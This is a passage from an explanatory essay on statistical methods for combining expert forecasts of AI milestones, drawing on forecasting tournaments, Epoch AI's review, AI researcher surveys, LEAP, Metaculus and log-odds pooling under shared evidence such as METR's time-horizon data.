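If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' answers would imply a 0.003% chance of all four happening and the experts' answers a 0.2% chance, which gives the odds of 65 to 1. But if the outcomes were so closely linked that AI never achieved one without also achieving every outcome the group considered more likely, the chance of all four would be the chance of the least likely one. For both groups that was gold at the IMO, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Adding the three benchmarks to the IMO result would then leave the experts' weight unchanged at 0.79.

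The correct weight probably lies between 0.79 and 0.98, but nobody can calculate its exact value because the tournament asked for each probability separately. Organizers could fix this in future surveys by also asking conditional questions, such as how likely gold at the IMO would be if models reached a given score on MATH.

The later results have the same weakness. On the programming scores, the time horizon and the Riemann hypothesis, AI did better than the median expert expected at work with checkable answers. Someone who predicted fast progress on everything would have beaten most panelists on all three, even with no ability to tell which milestones would come first. If progress slowed, the same person would do badly on every question.

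### From short forecasts to long ones

Even a reliable short-run record helps only if forecasters with good records are also better at forecasting AGI. There is little evidence of this from the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various existential risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero.

This limits what score-based weights can achieve. If expert i has weight wᵢ and gives an event the probability qᵢ, then

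Σ wᵢqᵢ = simple average of the qᵢ + n × cov(w, q),

where n is the number of experts and cov(w, q) is the covariance between their weights and their probabilities. If accurate forecasters don't hold different long-run views from inaccurate ones, the covariance is near zero and the weighted pool gives almost the same answer as the equally weighted one. It will just rely on fewer people. The finding concerns risks and not milestone dates, for which the correlation could be stronger.

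The weights matter when the groups disagree, but the pooled forecast stays within the range of the groups' forecasts. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. Equal weights give a pooled forecast of 5%, the weights from the IMO result give 7.3%, and the weights from all four AI outcomes give almost 9%.

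Applying the tournament's weights to LEAP would push the combined AGI date later, even though the domain experts gained weight because they expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did in 2022. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years before the experts'. The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. LEAP recruited its experts separately, so the analyst would also be weighting one group of people by another group's forecasting record.

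Individual forecasters also change their minds. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after a new model had raised the estimate from about 5 hours to about 12 (with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours), she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative (Cotra, 2026). Scoring her January forecast in December would test a view she no longer held, but it would be unfair to compare her March view with someone else's January forecast, because she had seen newer evidence.

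The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because he reduced the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. His date depends on how fast he thinks the horizon is growing and how long he thinks it has to be, but METR's data can test only the first. By contrast, when LEAP asked panelists again after nine months to rate the size of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

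Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself. If the analyst scores everyone on the same dates, a forecaster who learns quickly will earn a higher weight. But that weight measures how well she updates, so the analyst should apply it to her latest forecast. It is a weaker measure of how accurately she forecasts far in advance.

Benchmarks also differ from the milestones they stand in for. Naam compared the extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours with OpenAI and Google data on tasks their own staff give to AI. It was 133 times as long as the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times as long as the one in Google's (about 9 minutes). These tasks are messier than METR's and may include some that are impossible, so the ratio overstates any error in the benchmark. Still, LEAP's definition of AGI concerns whole occupations, and someone who forecasts automatically scored tests well may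 not forecast AGI well.

### Cooke's classical model

BMA gives more weight to forecasters who assigned more probability to what happened, even when there are few outcomes to judge by. Roger Cooke's "classical model" is designed for cases where the outcome of interest has no record. Experts answer both the questions of interest and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Only their performance on the calibration questions determines their weights.

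For each question, an expert usually gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, to which she has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell in each range, and p₁ to p₄ are those four probabilities, the analyst calculates

D = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ),

where N is the number of questions and an empty range counts as zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. (The analyst looks this up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

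Suppose there are ten questions. For expert C, five of the true answers fall between the expert's 5th and 50th percentiles, four between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th. The statistic D is 1.5 and the calibration score is 0.68. For expert D, two fall between the 5th and 50th percentiles, four between the 50th and 95th, and four above the 95th. The statistic is 12.5 and the score is 0.006.

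The second part of the method is an information score, which measures how much more concentrated an expert's distributions are than a flat one covering the same range. The weight is proportional to calibration times information, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. Narrow distributions help an expert only if she is reasonably well calibrated. If expert D's distributions were twice as informative as expert C's, D would still get less than 2% of the weight. The analyst then combines the forecasts in an ordinary linear pool, often choosing the cutoff that gives the pool itself the best score.

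The method has a good record in fields such as volcanology, public health and engineering. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke compared it with equal weights in 33 studies. It outperformed equal weights in all but one study when they set and tested the weights on the same questions. Its advantage was smaller when they tested the weights on different questions, which is the fairer comparison.

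Applying Cooke's method to AI would require few questions compared with BMA's macroeconomic tests, since none of the 49 studies in Cooke's later comparison used more than 21. An organizer could ask about next year's benchmark scores, data-center capacity, AI companies' revenue and the share of workers who use AI. LEAP already asks many such questions, but it usually collects 25th and 75th percentiles, which reveal less about overconfidence in the tails than Cooke's 5th and 95th.

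The questions would have to cover different subjects, because the calibration test also assumes independent outcomes. If ten benchmarks all rise faster than expected for the same reason, nearly every expert will fail the test. One expert might score 0.006 and another 0.0006, and without a cutoff the first would get ten times the weight for being slightly less surprised. The usual cutoff wouldn't help much, since it could exclude the whole panel.

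The longer gap is between the calibration questions and AGI. A volcanologist can be tested on the same kinds of eruption they are asked to forecast, but next year's benchmark scores are a weak test of beliefs about 2050. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and the results will show whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight. If the AI Futures Project's current dates are right, the milestones will arrive before those results can be used to forecast them.

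## How published AI timelines have been combined

Few AI forecasts have resolved, so most published combinations of AI timelines use simpler methods than weighting sources by past accuracy. Some count every respondent equally, some take a median, and one group asked its own staff how much they trusted each source. The choice of method has usually affected the early and late dates more than the median date.

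### Epoch AI's review of models and people

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, used two rules to combine forecasts of transformative or general AI in the same review. The review covered five quantitative models and five judgment-based forecasts by individuals or groups, as they stood around the end of 2022. Epoch combined the models with a linear pool, which gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2089. It combined the judgment-based forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, which gave a 50% chance by 2045.

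Eight staff members set the weights by judging how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this question. Half of the models' weight went to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model. It estimates how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system, using the human brain and evolution as benchmarks, and predicts when that much will be affordable. Davidson's model, which Epoch AI lists as "semi-informative priors", received the second-largest weight. The other three extrapolate from past jumps in economic growth, from progress toward simulating a whole brain, and from the rate of major discoveries in AI.

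| Model | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 23.5% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | 3.1% |
| Phase transitions in growth | 0.16 | 8% | 1.3% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | 0.8% |
| Insights | 0.03 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Linear pool | 1.00 | | 28.9% |

For 2050, the calculation gives 29%, while Epoch AI published 27%. Epoch AI pooled gamma curves fitted to each model's figures, and a gamma curve can't pass through every point, which probably explains the difference. The calculation also gives 6% for 2030 and 51% for 2100, compared with Epoch AI's 8% and 54%. These gaps are small, but they affect the median because the pooled curve is so flat. A straight line between 29% in 2050 and 51% in 2100 crosses 50% around 2098, nine years after the published median.

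The difference between the two rules explains almost none of the 44-year gap between the models' forecasts and the people's. The next table shows the results of applying both rules to both groups, using Epoch AI's weights and the probabilities it lists for each source.

| | Models, linear pool | Models, geometric mean of odds | People, linear pool | People, geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
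| By 2030 | 6% | 6% | 24% | 24% |
| By 2050 | 29% | 24% | 57% | 57% |
| By 2100 | 51% | 51% | 85% | 88% |

The gap comes from the forecasts themselves. The probability of AI by 2050 was 25% or less in four of the five models and at least 40% in every judgment-based forecast.

The weights mattered more than the choice between these two rules. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83. With that person's weights, the linear pool gives a 41% probability by 2050 and a median around 2066. Another staff member gave biological anchors a weight of only 0.14, which lowers the probability by 2050 to 16% and moves the median past 2100.

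Epoch AI warned that the choice of aggregation method mattered even more than the weights. That would be true of quantile averaging, which averages dates instead of probabilities. Because the insights model has a median later than the year 3000, even a weight of 0.03 would make the combined median at least 27 years later than if the model's median were 2100, and no earlier than 2102.

### Are models rival hypotheses?

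Epoch AI treated models and people differently because each model starts from different assumptions, while people's forecasts already take everything into account. It interpreted each model's weight as the probability that the model's assumptions are right. This is Bayesian model averaging before any updating, with the staff's opinions as prior weights. It combined people's forecasts according to what it called "forecasting best practices".

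Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one set of assumptions is right, but these five models aren't mutually exclusive. Davidson's model deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do, so someone could accept it as a starting point and still believe Cotra's. The weight of 0.28 on Davidson's model is therefore closer to a judgment about how much to rely on historical base rates than to a probability that the model is true. Epoch AI found that its staff disagreed mainly about how much to rely on base rates.

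Brain emulation is a separate route to AI, not a rival account of the same route. If both routes were open and independent, with a 47% and a 25% chance of succeeding by 2050, the chance that at least one succeeded by then would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or about 60%. A linear pool of the two can't exceed 47% because it is a weighted average. Epoch AI recognized that emulation isn't necessary for transformative AI and that progress on the two routes probably isn't independent, so the 60% is only an illustration.

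The weights also don't account for the possibility that all five models are wrong. Epoch AI scaled each person's answers to add up to one, so a staff member who gave every model a 10% chance of being accurate would have had the same weights as one who gave each model 20%. Epoch AI described the resulting weights as rough measures of relative trustworthiness, which is more defensible than treating them as probabilities.

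The judgment-based group is mixed too. Three of its five forecasts already combine the views of several people: a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers, a forecast by 314 users of the forecasting platform Metaculus, and one by eight members of Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record. The group also includes Cotra's personal forecast, which she derived from an updated version of her own model, so the model-based and judgment-based forecasts aren't really separate sources.

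The distinction between models and people made little practical difference here, although a model resembles a hypothesis more than a person does. The linear pool is a reasonable choice for sources that contradict each other, and newer forecasts would probably have changed the 2045 date more than a different pooling rule would. Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median alone moved from 2039 to 2031 by 2025.

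### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers in their 2023 survey, then combined the curves in equally weighted linear pools. The pool for all tasks covers 1,714 respondents and gives a date of 2047. The pool for all occupations covers 774 respondents and gives 2116. In 2022, the corresponding dates were 2060 and 2164.

Adamczewski reproduced these curves in 2024 and proposed a different summary. He merged the two questions, giving them equal weight, and took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean.

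| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2073 date comes mostly from merging the questions. When Adamczewski analyzed each question separately with his preferred method, he got nearly the same median years as the original survey. The rule affects the spread more than the median. His curve takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, while the curve produced by the mean takes 79 years for tasks and almost 800 for occupations.

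The mean has such a long tail because a large minority of respondents thought full automation of labor was very unlikely for centuries. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%. A pooled probability of about 50% in those years therefore reflects disagreement between many researchers who were almost certain of opposite outcomes, rather than a typical researcher's uncertainty.

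The median also hides this division. Suppose that 52 of 100 researchers give automation a 5% chance by some year and the other 48 give it 95%. The mean is 48% and the median is 5%. If three people switch from the first group to the second, the mean rises to 51% and the median jumps to 95%. A median curve can therefore climb steeply and suggest confidence when the respondents are almost evenly split.

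Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same result for probabilities and dates, and he considered the mean a reasonable option. He was much more confident about showing the range of individual answers next to the combined curve. The band around the published curve was a 95% confidence interval for the mean, which narrows as more people respond, even if they disagree as much as before. Grace and colleagues pointed this out, but a casual reader could easily mistake a narrow band for agreement.

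The results changed little when Adamczewski fitted other standard distributions, such as the Weibull, or used a fitting method that penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

Adamczewski couldn't apply the geometric mean of odds to the survey, because a single answer of 0% or 100% overrides all the others. If a survey contains both, the result is undefined.

Answers of 0% or 100% were common. The median respondent asked about the chance that all occupations would be automated within ten years answered 0%. More than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople gave a 100% chance of automation by 2073. The fitted curves added more extreme values, because many of them were indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in most years. Computers make this worse because they store tiny numbers precisely but round numbers very close to 1 to exactly 1, which favors high probabilities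 over equally extreme low ones.

One remedy is to replace the most extreme answers with less extreme ones before averaging, which statisticians call winsorizing. But the result then depends heavily on the cutoff. Suppose four researchers give probabilities of 0%, 0%, 20% and 60%:

| Rule | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds, cut off at 10% and 90% | 21% |
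| Geometric mean of odds, cut off at 1% and 99% | 7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, cut off at 0.1% and 99.9% | 2% |

Adamczewski similarly found in the real data that, for both tasks and occupations, the ordinary mean was roughly the same as the geometric mean of odds after forecasts below about 10% were raised to that level and those above about 90% were lowered to that level. A researcher's 0.1% forecast therefore affects a linear pool of this survey much as a 10% forecast would.

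He considered this an extreme cutoff, partly because the survey asked half of the respondents for the dates at which they would give 10% and 90%. It would be odd to ask for those probabilities and then consider them barely credible. Still, there are good reasons to distrust the most extreme answers. People often write 0% when they mean "very unlikely", and nobody has shown that these researchers can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance decades ahead. The pooled date for occupations also moved 48 years between two surveys about a year apart, which suggests that few respondents had good grounds for near-certainty. A cutoff between 1% and 10% seems easier to defend than taking the answers literally, but the survey data don't show which cutoff is right.

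### Separating disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects

A combined forecast can also help explain why experts disagree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, where rapid progress means that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They then forecast the US economy, both overall and under each scenario.

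The study used two combination rules. For the main results, Karger and colleagues took the medians of the respondents' 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. To show disagreement, they fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves in a linear pool. For economists' forecasts of annual GDP growth to 2030, the medians of the 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.0% and 4.0%, while the pool's 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.7% and 4.6%. The pool is wider because it includes the economists' disagreement. Karger and colleagues didn't present it as the most accurate forecast, and they cited the theorem that linear pools of calibrated forecasts aren't calibrated.

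They then split the pool's variance into four parts. One example is the AI professionals' forecast of 2050 labor force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work. The professionals' median forecast was 60% overall and 54% under rapid progress. The pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points and a variance of about 47.

| Source of variance | AI professionals | Economists |
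|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario | 34% | 57% |
| Disagreement between forecasters within a scenario | 62% | 40% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The first two rows give the usual split between uncertainty and disagreement, calculated separately for rapid and slower progress and then averaged using the scenarios' probabilities as weights. The last two rows depend on Δ, the difference between the pooled means under rapid and slower progress. If pᵢ is forecaster i's probability of rapid progress, the third row is Δ² times the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the fourth is Δ² times the variance of the pᵢ.

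This is why the fourth part is so small. Suppose half of the forecasters give rapid progress a 10% chance, half give it 30%, and Δ is six points. The variance of the probabilities is 0.01, so this disagreement contributes 36 × 0.01 = 0.36, which is less than 1% of the total of 47 because opinions within each scenario vary so widely.

Karger and colleagues concluded that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI will do to the economy and much less about how fast AI will improve. Their evidence is better for 2030 than for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI's abilities in 2030 but not over the next twenty years. If two people both expect moderate progress by 2030, but one expects AGI in 2035 and the other in 2080, they will probably give different forecasts for 2050. The calculation would count this disagreement about AI timelines as one about economics.

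Grouping the scenarios adds to this problem. The survey collected 10th and 90th percentiles only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so the calculation treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. Disagreement within that combined scenario accounts for 52% of the total variance in the AI professionals' participation forecasts. Some of that disagreement may come from respondents who expect different rates of progress within the same category. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that respondents could have interpreted the scenarios differently, but judged from the respondents' written explanations that the effect was limited.

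The researchers also had to infer each person's distribution for slower progress by subtracting the rapid scenario from the overall forecast, which sometimes gave impossible results. Suppose a forecaster expects 60% participation overall, with a standard deviation of 3 points (a variance of 9). She gives rapid progress a 15% chance and, if it happens, expects 54% with a standard deviation of 5. The rapid scenario alone contributes 0.15 × (5² + 6²), or about 9.2, to her overall variance. That is more than 9, so slower progress would need a negative variance. For this question, the researchers dropped 24% of the AI professionals' forecasts because of such inconsistencies.

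A survey could use the same method to find out why experts disagree about milestone dates, by asking for separate forecasts under each theory of what AI still needs. The scenarios would have to describe the whole period up to the milestone. Otherwise, later progress would again be counted in the wrong category.

### What LEAP and Metaculus do

In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues report the median of the experts' 50th-percentile forecasts as the headline figure for most questions and use a linear pool to show the full range of expert opinion. For the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, they instead report averages, because each expert's probabilities add up to 100% and the averages do too.

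Medians don't have this property. Suppose three experts give these probabilities for a milestone date:

| | Before 2035 | 2035–2049 | 2050 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Second expert | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Third expert | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The medians for the three periods add up to only 90%. Taking the median of the cumulative probabilities instead avoids this problem. The median chance of arrival is 30% before 2035 and 70% before 2050, which implies 30% for the first period, 40% for the second and 30% for the third.

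According to its FAQ as of October 2025, Metaculus also uses a median for its main "community prediction" and gives recent forecasts more weight. This suits AI forecasting, where opinions change within months, because forecasts made before a major new model count for less than those made afterward. The FAQ notes that the combined probabilities for a group of questions about mutually exclusive outcomes need not add up to 100%.

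In an older post about its AI forecasts, Metaculus described a second aggregate, the "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to people who had forecast well in the past. It also extremized the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100% to correct for systematic human biases. The Metaculus FAQ still mentions an aggregate that uses track records, but those records cover questions on many subjects, so they may not identify the people who forecast AI best.

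According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast of a date or quantity. Someone who put no probability on the date when a milestone arrived would therefore score ln 0.01, or about −4.6, instead of minus infinity.

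## What averaging does when experts share evidence

Most published AI timelines combine forecasts with a mean, a median or a geometric mean of odds. All three keep the combined probability of an event between the lowest and highest forecasts. The right probability may fall outside that range, depending on how much of their evidence the experts share.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates this with a coin that someone will flip tomorrow. Nobody knows the coin's bias, and every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so a sensible forecast starts at 1/2. Two experts each see the coin come up heads once today, and each raises the forecast to 2/3. If both saw the same flip, they have evidence from only one flip, and the right combined forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the right combined forecast is 3/4.

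The experts report 2/3 either way. An analyst who sees only the reports can't tell the two cases apart, so any rule she applies to them must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. She has to know or assume something about where the reports came from.

### Adding up the evidence

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so log-odds are a natural unit for the strength of evidence.

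Suppose that n experts have all used the same shared evidence, which by itself would justify log-odds of S. Expert i also has private evidence worth vᵢ, and so reports Lᵢ = S + vᵢ. Someone who knew everything would have log-odds of S + v₁ + … + vₙ. Since vᵢ = Lᵢ − S, this full-information answer is

L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ − (n − 1)S.

The sum of the reports counts the shared evidence n times, and the last term removes the n − 1 extra copies. Neyman gives the corresponding rule for experts who share only a starting probability, or prior. The formula here treats the shared evidence as part of that prior.

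For a milestone date, the analyst can make the same correction to the experts' densities:

f(t) = c × f₁(t) × f₂(t) × … × fₙ(t) / s(t)ⁿ⁻¹,

where s(t) is the density that the shared evidence alone would justify and c makes the total probability one. Suppose the shared evidence gives 20% to arrival before 2030, 30% to the 2030s and 50% to later dates or never. Two experts with private evidence both say 30%, 30% and 40%. Averaging leaves the chance of arrival before 2030 at 30%, but the formula raises it to 42%.

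The formula requires the experts to start from the same prior and update correctly. Their private evidence must also be conditionally independent, meaning that once someone knows the shared evidence and the outcome, learning one expert's private evidence tells them nothing more about another's.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives a coin example that meets this condition. A coin is drawn at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two experts forecast whether it is the two-headed one. After seeing one flip land heads, each expert gives a probability of 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. If they saw different flips, the formula gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5, which is correct.

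Neyman's coin doesn't meet the condition because its flips are independent given the coin's bias, but not given tomorrow's result. The chance that two flips today both land heads is 1/2 if tomorrow's flip will be heads and 1/6 if it will be tails. Seeing two heads therefore triples the odds of heads tomorrow, but the formula quadruples them and gives a probability of 4/5 instead of 3/4. The error can grow with more experts. If ten experts each see a different flip land heads, the right answer is 11/12, or about 92%, but the formula gives 99.9%.

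AI forecasts are probably more like Neyman's coin. Much of the experts' evidence concerns how fast AI is improving, but even perfect knowledge of that pace would leave a milestone's date uncertain, because the date also depends on how difficult the milestone turns out to be. An analyst who used the formula for AI milestones would therefore risk overconfidence even if she knew exactly which evidence the experts shared.

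The formula can be wrong even when the experts know about unrelated things. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of getting enough chips and, independently, a 50% chance of finding a better training method. One expert learns only that it will get the chips, and another only that it will find the method. If the milestone has a 95% chance with both and 25% otherwise, each expert says 60%, the average of 95% and 25%. If it instead has a 70% chance with both, 50% with one and 0% with neither, each expert again says 60%. The right combined answer is 95% in the first case and 70% in the second, but the formula gives 75% in both. Satopää and colleagues use a more abstract example of this kind to show that the best combination can depend on details that can't be inferred from the forecasts.

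### Five experts who all say 60%

Suppose five experts start by giving a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, or odds of 0.25. They all read the same benchmark report, which quadruples the odds to 1, or a 50% chance. Each expert also has private evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the five pieces are conditionally independent. All five report odds of 1.5, or a 60% chance.

Averaging gives 60%. The correct forecast combines the shared 50% prior with all five pieces of private evidence, which gives odds of 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, or 88%.

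An analyst who thinks the experts have no evidence in common might use multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the prior odds by each expert's update. Each expert's odds rose from 0.25 to 1.5, a factor of 6. Multiplying by all five updates counts the benchmark report five times and gives pooled odds of 0.25 × 6⁵ = 1,944, or a probability of 99.95%.

The table also shows what happens if the experts have only the report or only their private evidence.

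| Evidence | Each expert says | Average | Multiplicative pooling | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared only | 50% | 50% | 99.6% | 50% |
| Private only | 27% | 27% | 65% | 65% |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 99.95% | 88% |

Averaging is right when all the evidence is shared, and multiplicative pooling is right when it is all private. With both kinds, neither rule is right. The average log-odds are

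(L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n = S + (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n,

so the geometric mean of odds counts the shared evidence in full and each piece of private evidence at 1/n of its strength. Neyman describes the result as the forecast of a hypothetical expert whose evidence is only as strong as the average expert's. Multiplicative pooling counts each piece of private evidence in full, but counts the shared evidence n times.

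The linear pool gives the same answers in the table because the experts agree. When they disagree, 1/n no longer describes exactly how the linear pool treats private evidence, and the pool can dilute that evidence even more. In another of Neyman's examples, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and another looks under the second, and neither sees it. Each gives 0.04% to the bed they checked and 49.98% to each of the others. The linear pool gives the third bed only 50%, leaving 50% for the two beds that the experts checked. The logarithmic pool gives the third bed 95%, and multiplicative pooling, which is the right method here, gives it 99.8%.

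Often only some of the experts have used a piece of evidence. If k of the n experts have used it, and the different pieces are conditionally independent, the geometric mean of odds counts it at k/n of its strength. Suppose the five experts start at 20%. Four of them read a report that doubles the odds, and the fifth has inside knowledge that also doubles them. All five say 33%, so the average is also 33%. The right answer is 50%, because the odds should double twice. The average gives the report four times as much influence as the inside knowledge, although the two are equally strong.

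Some of the differences between experts' AI forecasts probably reflect error rather than private evidence, such as the effect of question wording in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Satopää and colleagues note that averaging suits a model in which forecasters measure the same thing with independent errors, but they find this model implausible because it implies that everyone applies the same procedure to the same data and makes many small mistakes. Even so, averaging reduces any independent errors in the forecasts, whereas adding up the experts' updates also adds up their mistakes.

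### Why agreement says little about accuracy

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence if they reached it separately. Suppose ten experts each say whether a milestone will arrive by 2035, and each relies on an indicator that is right 80% of the time. If they use ten different indicators with independent errors, they will all agree only about 11% of the time, but when they do, they will be wrong about one time in a million. If they all use the same indicator, they will always agree, and they will be wrong 20% of the time.

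Unanimity is also a reason to suspect shared evidence. In this example, unanimity is about nine times as likely when the experts use the same indicator as when they use different ones. An analyst who initially considered the two arrangements equally likely should put about a 90% chance on the shared indicator after seeing a unanimous panel. The chance that the panel is wrong is then about 18%, almost as high as for a single expert.

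Experts can also agree while missing something they could work out together. In an example from *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), Alice and Bob both see a coin flip, and each privately receives a number, 0 or 1. They forecast whether the two numbers differ, which happens 10% of the time after heads and 90% of the time after tails. Neither number helps without the other, so both forecast 10% after heads and 90% after tails. They always agree, yet they could be certain of the answer if they compared numbers. No rule that uses only their forecasts, including averaging, can recover this information.

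Agreement is more informative when experts' evidence is "substitutable", which roughly means that each piece is less useful to someone who already has the others. The Alice and Bob example shows that a weak version of this condition isn't enough.

Experts who read each other's forecasts can turn private evidence into shared evidence. If the five experts who said 60% compared their forecasts and knew that the benchmark report alone justified 50%, each could infer that the others had private evidence that multiplied the odds by 1.5. All five would move to 88%, and averaging their forecasts would give the right answer. If they instead moved toward the group's average, they would stay at 60%. Multiplicative pooling would be badly wrong in both cases.

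In theory, this kind of exchange should end in agreement. Neyman describes Robert Aumann's theorem that two people with the same prior can't disagree about a probability once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Scott Aaronson showed that people with the same prior can get close to agreement quickly by repeatedly exchanging estimates.

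Real forecasters often don't converge. Sarma and colleagues point out that superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured discussion. The participants may have started from different priors or distrusted each other's reasoning. The log-odds formula fails in either case because it assumes a common prior and correct updating.

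Forecasters also differ on how much weight to give a consensus. METR (2025) asked forecasters how various developments would change their expectations of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Experts thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but they disagreed more on this question than on some of the others. Their disagreement may be reasonable, because the strength of such a consensus as evidence depends on how the panelists reached it. Ten panelists who had each tried to replace researchers in their own laboratories would provide much stronger evidence than ten who had read the same evaluation.

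### What AI forecasters share

METR's data are probably the easiest shared evidence to trace. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used METR's time horizon to judge how fast AI was improving. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. On this measure, he estimated that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

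In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues called METR's trend "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation". Partly because of METR's new data, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Lifland's median date for an automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's shifted similarly. Cotra also relied on METR's data for her January 2026 forecast and her March revision.

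METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was also the main influence on the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. Lifland and colleagues ran several models, whose median dates for a superhuman AI researcher mostly fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. They obtained the earliest date, February 2027, by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the METR estimate. Another model extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI had automated. Both results rely on evidence about the same company, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

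If METR's measurements are wrong, everyone who relies on them will be wrong in the same direction. Cotra noted that the task suite behind her March update had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and METR had estimated many of the human times for long tasks instead of measuring them.

Suppose a hundred forecasters all start from METR's estimate of 12 hours for the best model at that time, assume a doubling time of four months, and ask when the horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. They will all say about 15 months. If the true starting point was at the bottom of METR's 95% interval (5.3 hours), the answer is 20 months, and if it was at the top (66 hours), the answer is 5 months. Averaging the hundred forecasts won't reduce the error from their shared starting estimate. The problem may get worse if measurement keeps getting harder, as Kinniment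 and colleagues warn.

Experts' AGI dates may not all depend on METR. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists about AGI and METR's benchmark in the same survey, so they all had a reason to think about the benchmark, but we can't tell from their answers how much it influenced their AGI dates. Their median AGI date of 2050 suggests that many of them gave a lot of weight to other considerations, since AIs would be able to do very long tasks within a few years if the exponential trend continued uninterrupted.

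Forecasters also share models and their input data. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which estimated a median AGI date of around 2050, is the most influential model based on computing power, according to Sarma and colleagues. Davidson's later model of how AI could speed up AI research extends the same general approach. Such models use trends in hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency, so revising one data series can move several forecasts at once. Sarma and colleagues report that analyses using updated trends in these models give central dates around 2030 instead of 2040.

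They also found that the field has few independent models or modelers, and that nobody has systematically replicated the main models. The biological anchors model is very sensitive to estimates of the brain's computing power, which vary by orders of magnitude. An error in one of these estimates could affect every forecast that uses it, including both of Cotra's entries in Epoch AI's review.

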